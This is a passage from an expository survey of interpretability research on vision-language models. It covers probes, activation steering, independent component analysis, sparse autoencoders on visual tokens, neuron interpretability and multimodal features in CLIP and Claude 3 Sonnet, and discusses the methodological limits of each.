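*Line of Sight* trained linear probes on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. Each probe was a single linear layer that took the residual stream at one layer of the model, averaged over all visual tokens, and predicted which of 1,000 classes the image belonged to. The classes came from ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs. Probes throughout the language model did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the outputs of self-supervised image networks, which learn from pictures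 without labels.

Probes can thus easily read the class of an image at any depth. This isn't very surprising, because CLIP's output already separates such classes well and the residual stream adds to vectors without overwriting them. The probes would probably succeed even if the language model never used the class.

The researchers therefore edited the class while the model ran. For a source class such as "chicken" and a target class such as "pizza", they averaged the activations over images of each and took the difference:

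$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{pizza}} - \bar{h}_{\text{chicken}}$$

They then steered with $v$ by adding a multiple of it at every visual token of a chicken photograph. They did this for 50 random pairs of classes and asked the model various questions about the edited images. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers on coherence and on how far they had moved toward the target, and its grades correlated strongly with human judgments.

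A moderate edit turned the chicken into a roasted chicken, and a stronger one turned it into a pizza. Two lions edited toward "backpack" became two people in lion costumes, then two people wearing backpacks. Hay bales edited toward "pizza" became a picnic, still outdoors. The edits changed the subject but often left the rest of the scene in place.

Edits worked best in the early layers. Setting all visual tokens to zero after layer 12 had little effect on the coherence of the descriptions, which suggests that the model had already extracted the necessary information from those tokens. But coherence is a poor measure of this, because a fluent description of the wrong picture would also score well.

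The researchers then tried to steer the descriptions with class directions derived from text. One was the difference between two class names' rows in the output matrix, and the other was the difference between the names' activations when the model read them as words. Neither worked better than a random direction, so in LLaVA-NeXT these simple text directions could not replace the direction that separates chickens from pizzas in pictures. This may not hold for every model or every way of deriving the directions, since Feucht and colleagues edited images in Qwen3-VL-2B along directions that its text-transcribing heads read.

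The edits give stronger evidence than the probes that the model uses a direction, because a probe can succeed on information the model never uses. If adding the "pizza" direction makes pizza appear in the output and adding a random direction doesn't, later layers must be responding to the "pizza" direction. The two methods can also give opposite results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image-only networks called vision transformers that were trained to count objects. In the middle layers, changing the tokens over objects affected the answer, even though probes recovered the count from them poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count well from those tokens, but changing them had little effect.

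If editing a model's activations along a direction changes its answer as intended, the model can respond to that direction, but it may not depend on it in ordinary runs. Yang and colleagues measured both in 18 open models, using rendered scenes of objects on a table. They tested whether a direction was sufficient by pushing an object's visual tokens toward a different answer and counting how often the model gave that answer. They tested whether it was necessary by replacing the part of the activation that distinguished the answers with an average over all answers, then measuring the loss of accuracy. In both tests, they subtracted the effect of a random edit of the same size.

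For "above or below", the push made the chosen answer about 37 percentage points more likely. Removing the information from an object's visual tokens lowered performance by at most 6.4 points on any question, perhaps because the model could get the same information from other positions. Probes could read the direction that part of an object faced, such as a mug's handle, fairly well, but the push changed answers about it by less than 2 points, so the models barely used this information.

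### Depth information that the answers don't follow

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) traced a failure of this kind from models' answers back to their activations. They asked eleven models from five families which of two objects was closer to the camera.

Nearer objects tend to sit lower in a picture and look larger. In the photographs Zou and Marttinen used, the lower object was closer in 76.3 percent of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, and the larger one was closer in 58.1 percent of pairs with a clear difference in size. A model could judge depth fairly well from these cues alone, so they rendered scenes in which they could set depth, size and vertical position separately, including some where the lower or larger object was farther away.

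Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4 percent of the time when height and size agreed with depth, but only 42.8 percent of the time when height conflicted with depth. In the conflicting cases, the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell to 7.4 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so LLaVA-OneVision was following the misleading height cue almost every time.

To see whether the activations contained the right order, Zou and Marttinen averaged the visual tokens over each object, giving $c_A$ and $c_B$, and trained a probe on the difference. They turned its weights into a direction $v$ of length one and computed

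$$z = v \cdot (c_A - c_B)$$

A positive $z$ means that the probe predicts object A is closer. The probe was trained on scenes where the closer object was equally often larger or smaller, and equally often higher or lower. Neither size nor vertical position alone could therefore show which object was closer, though a combination of the two still might.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was more than 97 percent accurate at every layer on rendered scenes, and 83 to 92 percent accurate on photographs. It was 84.4 percent accurate on pairs of object categories that had never occurred together in training, compared with 84.5 percent overall. On photographs where height was misleading, replacing the image with a grey one cut the readout's accuracy from 82.6 to 40.3 percent. Accuracy may have fallen below 50 percent because a token's position in the grid still shows which object is lower, and in these photographs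 the lower object is always the farther one.

On the rendered scenes with misleading height, $z$ gave the correct order 99.0 percent of the time, while the model's answers were correct 42.8 percent of the time. Zou and Marttinen then strengthened whatever order they had read from the model:

$$h_A' = h_A + \alpha\, n\, \text{sign}(z)\, v, \qquad h_B' = h_B - \alpha\, n\, \text{sign}(z)\, v$$

Here $n$ is the average length of a token's vector at that layer. The edit uses only the sign of $z$, not the true answer, so a wrong readout pushes the model toward the wrong object. The researchers chose the layer and the strength $\alpha$ on separate development scenes.

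The table gives the percentage of correct answers when height conflicts with depth.

| Model | Rendered, before | Rendered, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 80.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 | 47.0 | 46.5 | 61.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2 | 32.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0 | 37.6 | 39.6 | 38.2 |

In the first two models, later layers clearly can respond to the depth direction. These models most likely use it but normally give it too little weight relative to the cues. Gemma-4-12B is harder to explain, because probes recover depth almost perfectly from its activations after the first layer, yet strengthening the depth direction hardly changed its answers. Either the model doesn't use depth in this form, or the edit missed the place where it does. The gains on photographs are also modest, and in Qwen3-VL-8B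 the edit slightly lowered accuracy on photographs where the cues pointed to the correct answer.

### Counts and dog breeds

Counting shows a similar gap. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) showed four models pictures with one to nine objects. They trained one probe on activations at the last prompt position to predict the true count, and another to predict the count the model would state. The probes could read the true count at earlier layers than the stated one. In InternVL2-1B, they then shifted the activation from the direction for the stated number toward the direction for the true number. This raised accuracy from about 27 to 46 percent on one set of pictures, while shifting it in random directions didn't help.

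Here the researchers had to supply the true count to choose the direction. The gain shows that the direction can control the answer, but it isn't evidence that the model already had the right count. Zou and Marttinen's edit is more informative on that point because it takes its direction from the model's own activations.

Comparisons between probes and answers also give the probe an advantage, because it is trained on the exact task. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-NeXT 7B on photographs of dog breeds. Probes were 90.4 percent accurate on the vision encoder's output and 87.2 percent accurate after the connector, but the model's written answers were only 31.0 percent accurate. The probes had learned from labeled examples of the breeds, while only 0.17 percent of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning samples concerned fine-grained dog breeds. The model may represent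 the differences between breeds without having learned which names go with them.

That explanation must be incomplete, because a probe on the language model's average output reached only 37.5 percent. Even a classifier trained to identify the breed had difficulty doing so from that output. For spatial relations, by contrast, the model's answers were better than those of the probes on the encoder and connector. Those probes used an average over all the image's tokens, which may have removed much of the information about where each object was.

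Some visual properties are hard to find at any stage of processing. Yang and colleagues scaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. Probes scored 84 to 94 for position, compared with 51 for the models' answers, and 49 to 58 for orientation, compared with 15. On whether two blocks would fit together, the probes scored at most 20 and the answers scored 0. The difficulty with this last property seems to start before the language model has to put anything into words, although the information could be present in a form that these probes can't detect.

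### Finding directions without labels

Probes find only properties that researchers thought to label. Independent component analysis needs only the activations, and researchers use labels only to interpret the result. Kitano and colleagues applied it separately to each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They used the recordings described earlier, made from 740 COCO photographs with no text prompt.

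1. Start from one layer's stacked activations, $H$, with one row per visual token.
2. Subtract the average row $\mu$, then whiten the result, which means transforming it so that its columns are uncorrelated and have equal variance: $X = (H - \mu)K$, with $K$ chosen so that $\frac{1}{N}X^{T}X = I$ for $N$ tokens. This step usually keeps only the $k$ directions along which the tokens vary most.
3. Rotate the result, $S = XR$, choosing $R$ to make the columns of $S$ as independent as possible. Each column holds every token's score on one axis.
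4. For each axis, look at the image regions of the 100 tokens with the highest scores. The sign of an axis is arbitrary, so the lowest scores need checking too.

Independence is stronger than being uncorrelated. It means that a token's score on one axis gives no information about its score on another. FastICA searches for axes whose scores are distributed very differently from a bell curve, because mixtures of independent quantities tend to be closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves. An axis for zebras would meet this criterion, since nearly all tokens would score close to zero and a few would score very high.

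Kitano and colleagues found axes for zebras and broccoli in Qwen3-VL. Other axes responded to the upper left or lower right of the picture regardless of what was there, and some responded to black regions on different kinds of objects. They give only examples as evidence for color, but they counted object and position axes using fixed criteria. An axis was object-selective if more than half of its top 100 tokens came from the same category of object. It was position-selective if the standard deviation of those tokens' coordinates was smaller than the size of one token's image region.

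The position criterion is strict. In LLaVA-1.5, one token covers about 4 percent of the picture's width, so the top tokens must cluster tightly around one spot. They must also come from many photographs, since each photograph has only a few tokens near any spot. The object criterion does not require tokens from many photographs. One photograph gives LLaVA-1.5 576 tokens, so a single large zebra could supply most of the top 100. With 740 axes for 740 photographs, some "object" axes may correspond to one photograph rather than to a type of object.

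In all three models, object-selective axes were common in the shallow layers and rarer toward the middle. They became more common again in the deep layers of LLaVA and Gemma but stayed rare in Qwen3-VL. Position-selective axes became much more common in Qwen3-VL's deep layers but stayed fairly rare throughout the other two models. Kitano and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-VL's variable resolution and position encoding may help preserve layout, but the models differ in too many ways to tell. For Qwen3-VL, the trends held with 74, 265 or 740 axes and with five random seeds, although individual axes could change between runs.

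A model can keep information about objects even when fewer of its axes are object-selective. If information about zebras is spread over ten axes, none of them may meet the criterion, but a linear probe can still combine them to detect a zebra. The ImageNet probes in *Line of Sight* performed well throughout a model closely related to LLaVA-1.5, so a real loss is unlikely there. Kitano and colleagues didn't edit any axis during a run, so it remains unknown whether Qwen3-VL uses its zebra axis, or its many late position axes, when it writes an answer.

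## Sparse autoencoders applied to images

Standard independent component analysis finds at most as many axes as an activation has numbers, which is 4,096 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A model that distinguishes thousands of objects, textures and positions may need more. Sparse autoencoders can find many more features, but what they reveal about images depends largely on the activations they were trained on.

### Why a neuron may mix concepts

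The neuron is the obvious unit to study. It is a single number computed inside a layer's feed-forward step, and the larger that number is, the more of one fixed vector the neuron adds to the residual stream.

Many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated. In Inception v1, an early image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used this example in *Towards Monosemanticity* to argue that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction and letting the directions overlap.

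Suppose an activation had only two numbers but the model represented three properties: dog as (1, 0), grass as (−0.5, 0.87) and sky as (−0.5, −0.87). The first number changes with all three properties, so it can't identify any of them. Taking the activation's dot product with each direction gives a score for each property. A patch with a dog at strength 2 has the activation (2, 0), which scores 2 for dog and −1 for each of the others. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only dog. A patch with both dog and grass at strength 1 has the activation (0.5, 0.87), which scores about 0.5 for each of them, half their true strength, and −1 for sky. Overlapping directions therefore work well only when few properties are present at once.

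### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from unlabeled activations. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this version:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is an activation and $f(x)$ is a much longer list that gives the strength of each feature. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects one feature, $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the level at which each feature becomes active, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder returns the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ when no feature is active.

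Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could rebuild each activation from hundreds of features at once, and individual features might have no clear meaning.

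The penalty also weakens features that should be strong. The top-$k$ variant avoids this by keeping only the $k$ highest values of $f(x)$ and setting the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) uses $k = 50$. The drawback is that $k$ is the same for every image patch, whether it shows a blank wall or a crowded street.

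Researchers check a dictionary in two ways. They count the active features per token, written $L_0$, and they measure the reconstruction error, often as the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always returning the average activation $\bar{x}$. An average over all tokens can hide a poor fit to images or to text, so the visual tokens need separate scores.

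| Dictionary trained on | Data needed | Balance of images and text | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's text activations | Text only | No images in training | Whether visual tokens use features learned from text |
| Its image and text activations together | Images with text | Visual tokens usually dominate | Which features respond to images, text or both |
| The vision encoder's activations | Images only | No text in training | What the encoder makes available to the language model |

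### A text dictionary in a frozen model

Using a text dictionary takes the least work because ready-made ones exist for several language models, often with a written description of each feature. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the Gemma Scope collection took about 20 percent of GPT-3's total compute, and that relabeling the dictionaries for the collection's smallest model would take about half a million requests to a language model.

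Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a model to test the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoder dictionaries on images. They joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model with 26 layers. They trained only the linear connector between the two, first on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then on LLaVA-1.5's instruction samples. Because the language model was not trained on images, the dictionaries still described its features, apart from a small mismatch because Google trained them on the base model rather than the instruction-tuned version. The resulting multimodal model worked but was weak, scoring 39.6 percent on a test of questions about images, compared with 62.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

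For 5,000 examples, Venhoff and colleagues ran each layer's dictionary on the 256 visual tokens and computed

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert v_i^l - \hat{v}_i^l \rVert_2^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_l(v_i^l) \rVert_0\right)$$

where $v_i^l$ is visual token $i$ at layer $l$, $\hat{v}_i^l$ is its reconstruction, $N$ is the number of visual tokens and $n$ is the size of the dictionary. $E_l$ is the average error and $S_l$ is the share of the dictionary that is active on an average token. For comparison, they gave the language model a text-only version of each example. It began "Consider the following information:" and continued with the correct answer and then the question, so the text supplied what the picture would have shown.

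They also checked whether the active features matched the picture, using 1,000 examples. They removed features that were active on more than 5 percent of the images or 0.5 percent of the text used to write the descriptions. They then took the three strongest remaining features across all visual tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' descriptions strongly matched something in the image.

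The reconstruction error and the share of active features were high on visual tokens in the early layers and fell later, while the rate of matching descriptions rose steeply. All three measures converged around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with the language model's features in the early layers and fully mapped onto them by the middle-to-late layers.

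LatentLens found readable words in most visual tokens from the input onward, which seems to contradict this, though it studied other models. The difference could come from the dictionaries. Each Gemma Scope dictionary contains only the features of text at its own layer, and LatentLens found that early visual tokens resemble text from much later layers, so a layer-2 dictionary would fit them badly even if their content were clear from the start. Running the layer-18 dictionary on layer-2 visual tokens would help show whether the model translates images into text features late, or does so early but with the features that text has at later layers.

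Vector length may also matter. $E_l$ is a squared distance, so a token vector ten times as long has 100 times the error for the same mistake in direction. A long vector also pushes more features over their thresholds, which raises $S_l$. If visual tokens were much longer than text tokens here, as they were in the frozen models behind LatentLens, part of the early misfit comes from their length.

Kravets and colleagues repeated the measurements and found the late convergence in Gemma but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, where visual tokens never came to fit the text dictionaries. They then added the dictionary's reconstruction error on visual tokens to the connector's training loss. With this change, the strongest features matched the image more than three times as often on average, and the Llama model improved on most benchmarks. So a connector can express images in features learned from text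 without making the model worse, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such a connector.

A feature can also correctly identify an object in the image but activate most strongly on tokens outside that object. With Gemma-2-2B and a CLIP encoder, only 20.1 percent of the tokens that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside that object's bounding box. With a DINOv2 encoder, 92.7 percent did.

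### After the language model has learned from images

Training most multimodal language models changes the language model's weights, so a dictionary trained on the base model might no longer work well. Two small studies tested this on Intel's llava-gemma-2b, whose language model is a fine-tuned Gemma-2B. In a post they describe as work in progress, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on the original Gemma-2B. They applied these to llava-gemma-2b's activations for small photographs from 100 classes and counted how often each feature was among the most active for each class.

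At the input, the top feature for dolphin images was about cooking recipes and server deployment, and it appeared for 30 of 100 images. At layer 10, a feature for underwater animals and marine research appeared for 88 of them. At layer 12, a feature for cloud computing appeared for 89 of 100 cloud pictures. Clouds in the sky and cloud computing share only the English word, so this mistake suggests that the pictures activate something tied to the word "cloud".

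*Finding Language Concepts in a Multimodal Model*, by Feng, covered fewer images but also edited the model. An image of a pizza activated a feature for references to pizza, and an image of a coral reef activated feature 6878, described as oceanic fauna and their habitats. Chen and colleagues had found the same feature for dolphins. Other matches were poor, such as a rocking chair activating a feature for outdoor dining. When Feng subtracted a feature for "loyal companions, specifically dogs" while the model described a photograph of a dog, the model described hands holding a cell phone instead. This is one example, with no random direction subtracted for comparison, and the rest of the scene changed too, so the edit may have done more than remove the dog.

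Chen and colleagues also trained classifiers on the features, and these scored close to the vision encoder's own 0.85 (an average of precision and recall over the classes). This is weaker evidence for the transfer than the feature descriptions are, because a classifier could work with any features that differ between classes, even if their descriptions were all wrong.

### What a silent feature means

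Dictionaries trained on text are outside their training data when applied to images, so an inactive feature is ambiguous. If the "dog" feature stays at zero on a photograph of a dog, the visual tokens may not represent the dog as text does, or they may do so and the dictionary may have missed it because its detectors and thresholds were fitted to text.

If the reconstruction error is large, inactive features are only weak evidence that a concept is absent from the activation. But a small error doesn't prove that the dictionary captured everything, since information about a dog, for example, may account for very little of the variance in a token's activation. A more direct check would be to train a linear probe to detect dogs from the error itself, $e = x - \hat{x}$, where $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. If the probe succeeded, the dictionary would have missed information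 about dogs that the activation contained.

*SAE-V* (2025) shows how badly a text dictionary can fail on multimodal data. For each of three multimodal models, Lou, Li and colleagues trained one dictionary on text and another on web pages that mix text and images, using 100,000 samples per dictionary. They then ran both on multimodal data. The table gives the average number of active features.

| Model | Text dictionary | Image-and-text dictionary |
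|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

In Chameleon, the text dictionary stopped being sparse, which Lou and colleagues attribute to visual tokens absent from its training data. In Anole, a variant of Chameleon that can generate images, the count of active features was low, at 62.1. In both models, the text dictionary's reconstructions scored worse than setting every activation to zero, so a low count of active features is not evidence that a dictionary works on images.

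LLaVA-NeXT did not fail in this way. Text dictionaries trained on it also performed almost identically to those trained on Mistral-7B, the language model it was built from, which supports the findings of the two llava-gemma studies. Transfer seems to work better in models that learned language first than in models like Chameleon, which learned images and text together.

### Training on images and text together

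The joint dictionary reconstructed activations better in all three models. Its exposure to images cannot explain all of this advantage, because it also beat the text dictionary on Mistral-7B, a text-only model.

The training data for a sparse autoencoder on a multimodal model are hard to balance. The 50,000 image-question pairs that Naghashyar and colleagues used contained 28.4 million visual tokens and 3.2 million others, so about 90 percent of the positions in the full training set were visual. They trained several dictionaries on the same multimodal model, varying which positions counted toward the loss. Three started from a dictionary made for text, and their unexplained variance averaged 0.032 when trained on all positions, 0.037 on visual tokens only and 0.005 on text only. A dictionary trained on all positions from a random start did worst, at 0.050.

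The proportion of images to text used to train a joint dictionary affects which features it learns. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025) trained joint dictionaries on CLIP and similar models, which don't write text. It found that commonly used features were stable when the proportion changed, while rarely used ones were very unstable. If a joint dictionary has no feature for zebras, training it on a different proportion might have produced one.

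Some joint sparse autoencoders are trained to produce the correspondence between images and text that they are meant to find. *SAVERA* (2026) uses one encoder for activations from the vision encoder, the connector and text, with a separate decoder for each, and trains features from the connector to align with those from captions. This may be useful for connecting models, but agreement between images and words in such an autoencoder is partly a result of its training.

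### Training on the vision encoder alone

A dictionary for the vision encoder avoids the balance problem because it needs only images. Stevens and colleagues sampled activations of individual patches from CLIP and DINOv2, then subtracted the average and scaled each vector to length one before training sparse autoencoders on them. In CLIP they found a feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and Copacabana's sidewalk pattern but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest candidate in DINOv2 also responded to Brazilian images, but most strongly to images of lamps. Stevens and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned such cultural categories from captions.

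Features were tested by changing their strength in $f(x)$, decoding the result and adding back the original error $e$. Without $e$, the edited activation would also lack whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and a change in the output might come from that missing information instead of the feature.

These features describe the information in the vision encoder's output before the language model processes it. *SAVERA* mentions work by Pach and colleagues in which editing a vision encoder's sparse features changed a multimodal language model's output, so some of that information affects the answer. This doesn't show that the language model keeps the encoder's features as separate units.

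### Comparing dictionaries before and after visual training

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to study what visual training changed in the language model. Naghashyar and colleagues did this with LLaVA-More, which combines CLIP with Llama-3.1-8B, and searched for features that represent spatial relations.

1. They started from existing text dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, with more than a million features over all layers.
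2. They continued training them on LLaVA-More's activations, counting only the text positions. Text tokens can take in image content through attention, and their activations stay close enough to the original features for a comparison.
3. For each feature $f$, they compared its decoder direction before and after, $c_f = \cos(w_f^{\text{before}}, w_f^{\text{after}})$. A low value means that the direction turned a lot.
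4. They kept features that were active on image inputs and whose $c_f$ was in the lowest quarter, about 5 percent of the total.
5. Among these, they looked for features that were active more often on spatial questions than on general ones. They then replaced the questions with prompts such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image" and dropped the features that went silent.

Visual training explains only part of the rotation in step 3. The dictionary's training data also changed from general text to short questions about pictures, which would rotate some features even if the model hadn't changed. Continuing to train the dictionary on the original Llama with the same questions would show how many features rotate because of the data alone.

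The replacement prompt in step 5 still mentions positions, so a feature that responds to language about positions could pass the test. A follow-up paper, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), handles this better by keeping the text fixed and altering the image. The selected features became less active on average.

To see whether the model used these features, Naghashyar and colleagues removed each feature's direction from the activations at the text positions. Removing a feature tied to "above" lowered accuracy on spatial statements by 15.5 points, and removing one tied to "left of" lowered it by 9.1. Removing any of the six features with the largest effects lowered accuracy on general questions by at most 0.8 points. Batra and colleagues found average drops of 10.1, 12.3 and 14.6 points for the top features in three model families,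 again with little change on general questions.

Part of this contrast comes from the design. The researchers tested each feature on the spatial examples that activated it most, and removing a feature that is mostly inactive on general questions can't do much harm there. It is also unclear what the control was. Five of the six features have identical control figures in the two papers, but the first paper describes them as the effect of removing random features, and the second as the effect on non-spatial relations of removing the same feature. These controls would rule out different explanations.

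Naghashyar and colleagues also estimated which attention heads activate the spatial features. They used gradients to predict the effect of replacing the visual tokens with an average vector. A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, scored highest. One of them, in layer 13, attended to sensible regions for several questions about what was on top of what.

### Whether neurons would do as well

The work above assumes that dictionaries are worth using, but *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that they mostly aren't, because neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the earlier view that neurons are hard to interpret.

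The original Inception v1, an image model, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and 99 to 100 percent of those neurons became easy to interpret. The neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, though the figure depends on what counts as one function.

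Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) reported related results from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

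*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion study (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its loss on text by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so the Qwen result may not mean that larger models are simpler.

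Cammarata tested the argument on images, but in image classifiers, not language models. The measurements in language models were made on text, so they don't establish that a neuron with one function on text has the same function at a visual token.

Studying neurons would avoid the risk that a dictionary has missed something, because neurons are part of the model and an inactive one contributes almost nothing, whatever the input. However, a visual token already carries most of its content before any of the language model's neurons act on it. Studying those neurons can show how the language model responds to an image, but reading what the connector delivered still requires a lens, a probe or a dictionary.

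## Testing one feature on chosen images

After picking out a neuron or a dictionary feature, a researcher has to find out what it represents. Suppose a feature's top-activating images, the ones on which it is strongest, are ten photographs of dogs. The feature may represent dogs, but it may also represent fur, pets or animals on grass. If all of these descriptions fit the ten photographs, the photographs can't show which one is right, so the researcher needs to test the feature on images that fit some of the descriptions but not others.

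### People and places in CLIP

In 2005, neuroscientists described human neurons that responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, to drawings of her and to her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in the vision half of CLIP. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him and to a picture of the word "spider". For comparison, a face neuron in Inception v1 responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings of them or to text.

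CLIP's image encoder receives the word "spider" as pixels, so this neuron responds to different kinds of image. This doesn't show that an image and a text token activate the same neuron in a language model. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined a model that receives both and found that some neurons were active on both visual and text tokens, usually for matching concepts.

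Goh and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to Donald Trump across its whole range of activation, not just on the images that activated it most. They divided the range into bands of equal width and sampled images from each band. Filling the outermost bands required searching through millions of images. A person then sorted about 650 images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Among images with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 percent were related to Trump. Close associates such as Mike Pence activated the neuron more weakly.

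The same procedure gave a more mixed result for a neuron that responds to East Africa. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to come mostly from images about people's ethnicity. A researcher who looked only at the images with the strongest activations would have missed this pattern.

Sampling by activation level shows what a picture contains when the neuron is active at a given strength. It reveals little about how many pictures of Trump leave the neuron near zero, because a sample would rarely include them among the huge number of other images at that level. Goh and colleagues therefore also chose images by who was in them, searching for photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone and recording the typical activation for each person.

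### Photographs and a dictionary trained on text

The best-known examples of a large language model's features responding to images are in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). They trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, using only text. The largest had about 34 million features, but about 65 percent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

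One feature is most active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and is also active on photographs of it. Another responds to discussions of backdoors in computer code, which give an attacker a secret way in. It is also active on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewelry with a USB drive inside. The second case is more surprising, because a hidden camera doesn't look like code and people don't usually call it a backdoor. It suggests that the label "backdoors in code" is too narrow, and that the feature may represent something closer to covert access.

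These examples don't show how reliably such features respond to pictures, because Templeton and colleagues picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Their specificity scores come from text. For each of four features, they took roughly 1,000 activations from the dictionary's training data and had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the text matched the feature's description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Text that strongly activated a feature matched its description very well. They chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the scores don't describe typical features either.

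The steering experiments in "Scaling Monosemanticity" were also on text. Raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made the model identify itself as the bridge. This doesn't show that the model relies on the feature when it describes a photograph.

Some features were strongly active on many pictures, whatever they showed, so the strongest features on a photograph of the bridge could have little to do with bridges. Templeton and colleagues therefore removed features that were also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the strongest, followed by two features for San Francisco and its phone numbers and one for landmarks and nature trails.

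A picture of a singer works well for removing features that respond to any image. But it differs from a picture of the bridge in almost every respect, so a feature for red steel, suspension cables or water would also pass this filter.

### What weak activations mean

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical response to the study, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature". It estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the name fits less than 10 percent of the feature's activations. Anthropic's grader rated the bridge irrelevant to a typical piece of text where the feature was active. The estimate is rough and concerns text, but the same objection applies to a feature named after the images that activate it most strongly.

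Templeton and colleagues noticed that weak activations were less specific and offered several possible explanations. Each implies something different about images, so a researcher could test them.

| Possible explanation | What weakly activating images should show |
|---|---|
| Strength expresses the model's confidence | The bridge in fog, far away or partly hidden |
| The feature responds weakly to related things | Other San Francisco landmarks, other bridges |
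| The dictionary separated the features badly, or their directions overlap | Images with no obvious connection to the bridge |
| The label is slightly wrong | Something in common that the label leaves out |

The researchers saw weak activations for other San Francisco landmarks, which fits the second explanation, but several of the explanations could be true at once. They weren't very concerned about the weakest activations, because the largest ones affect the model's behavior most. They also found that rounding small activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

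A commenter on the critical post made a similar point and suggested weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a feature has ten activations of strength 10 on the bridge and 90 of strength 1 on other things. The name fits 10 percent of the activations but 53 percent of their total strength. The commenter added that the model may still use the weak activations, so a researcher who understands only the strong ones doesn't fully understand the feature.

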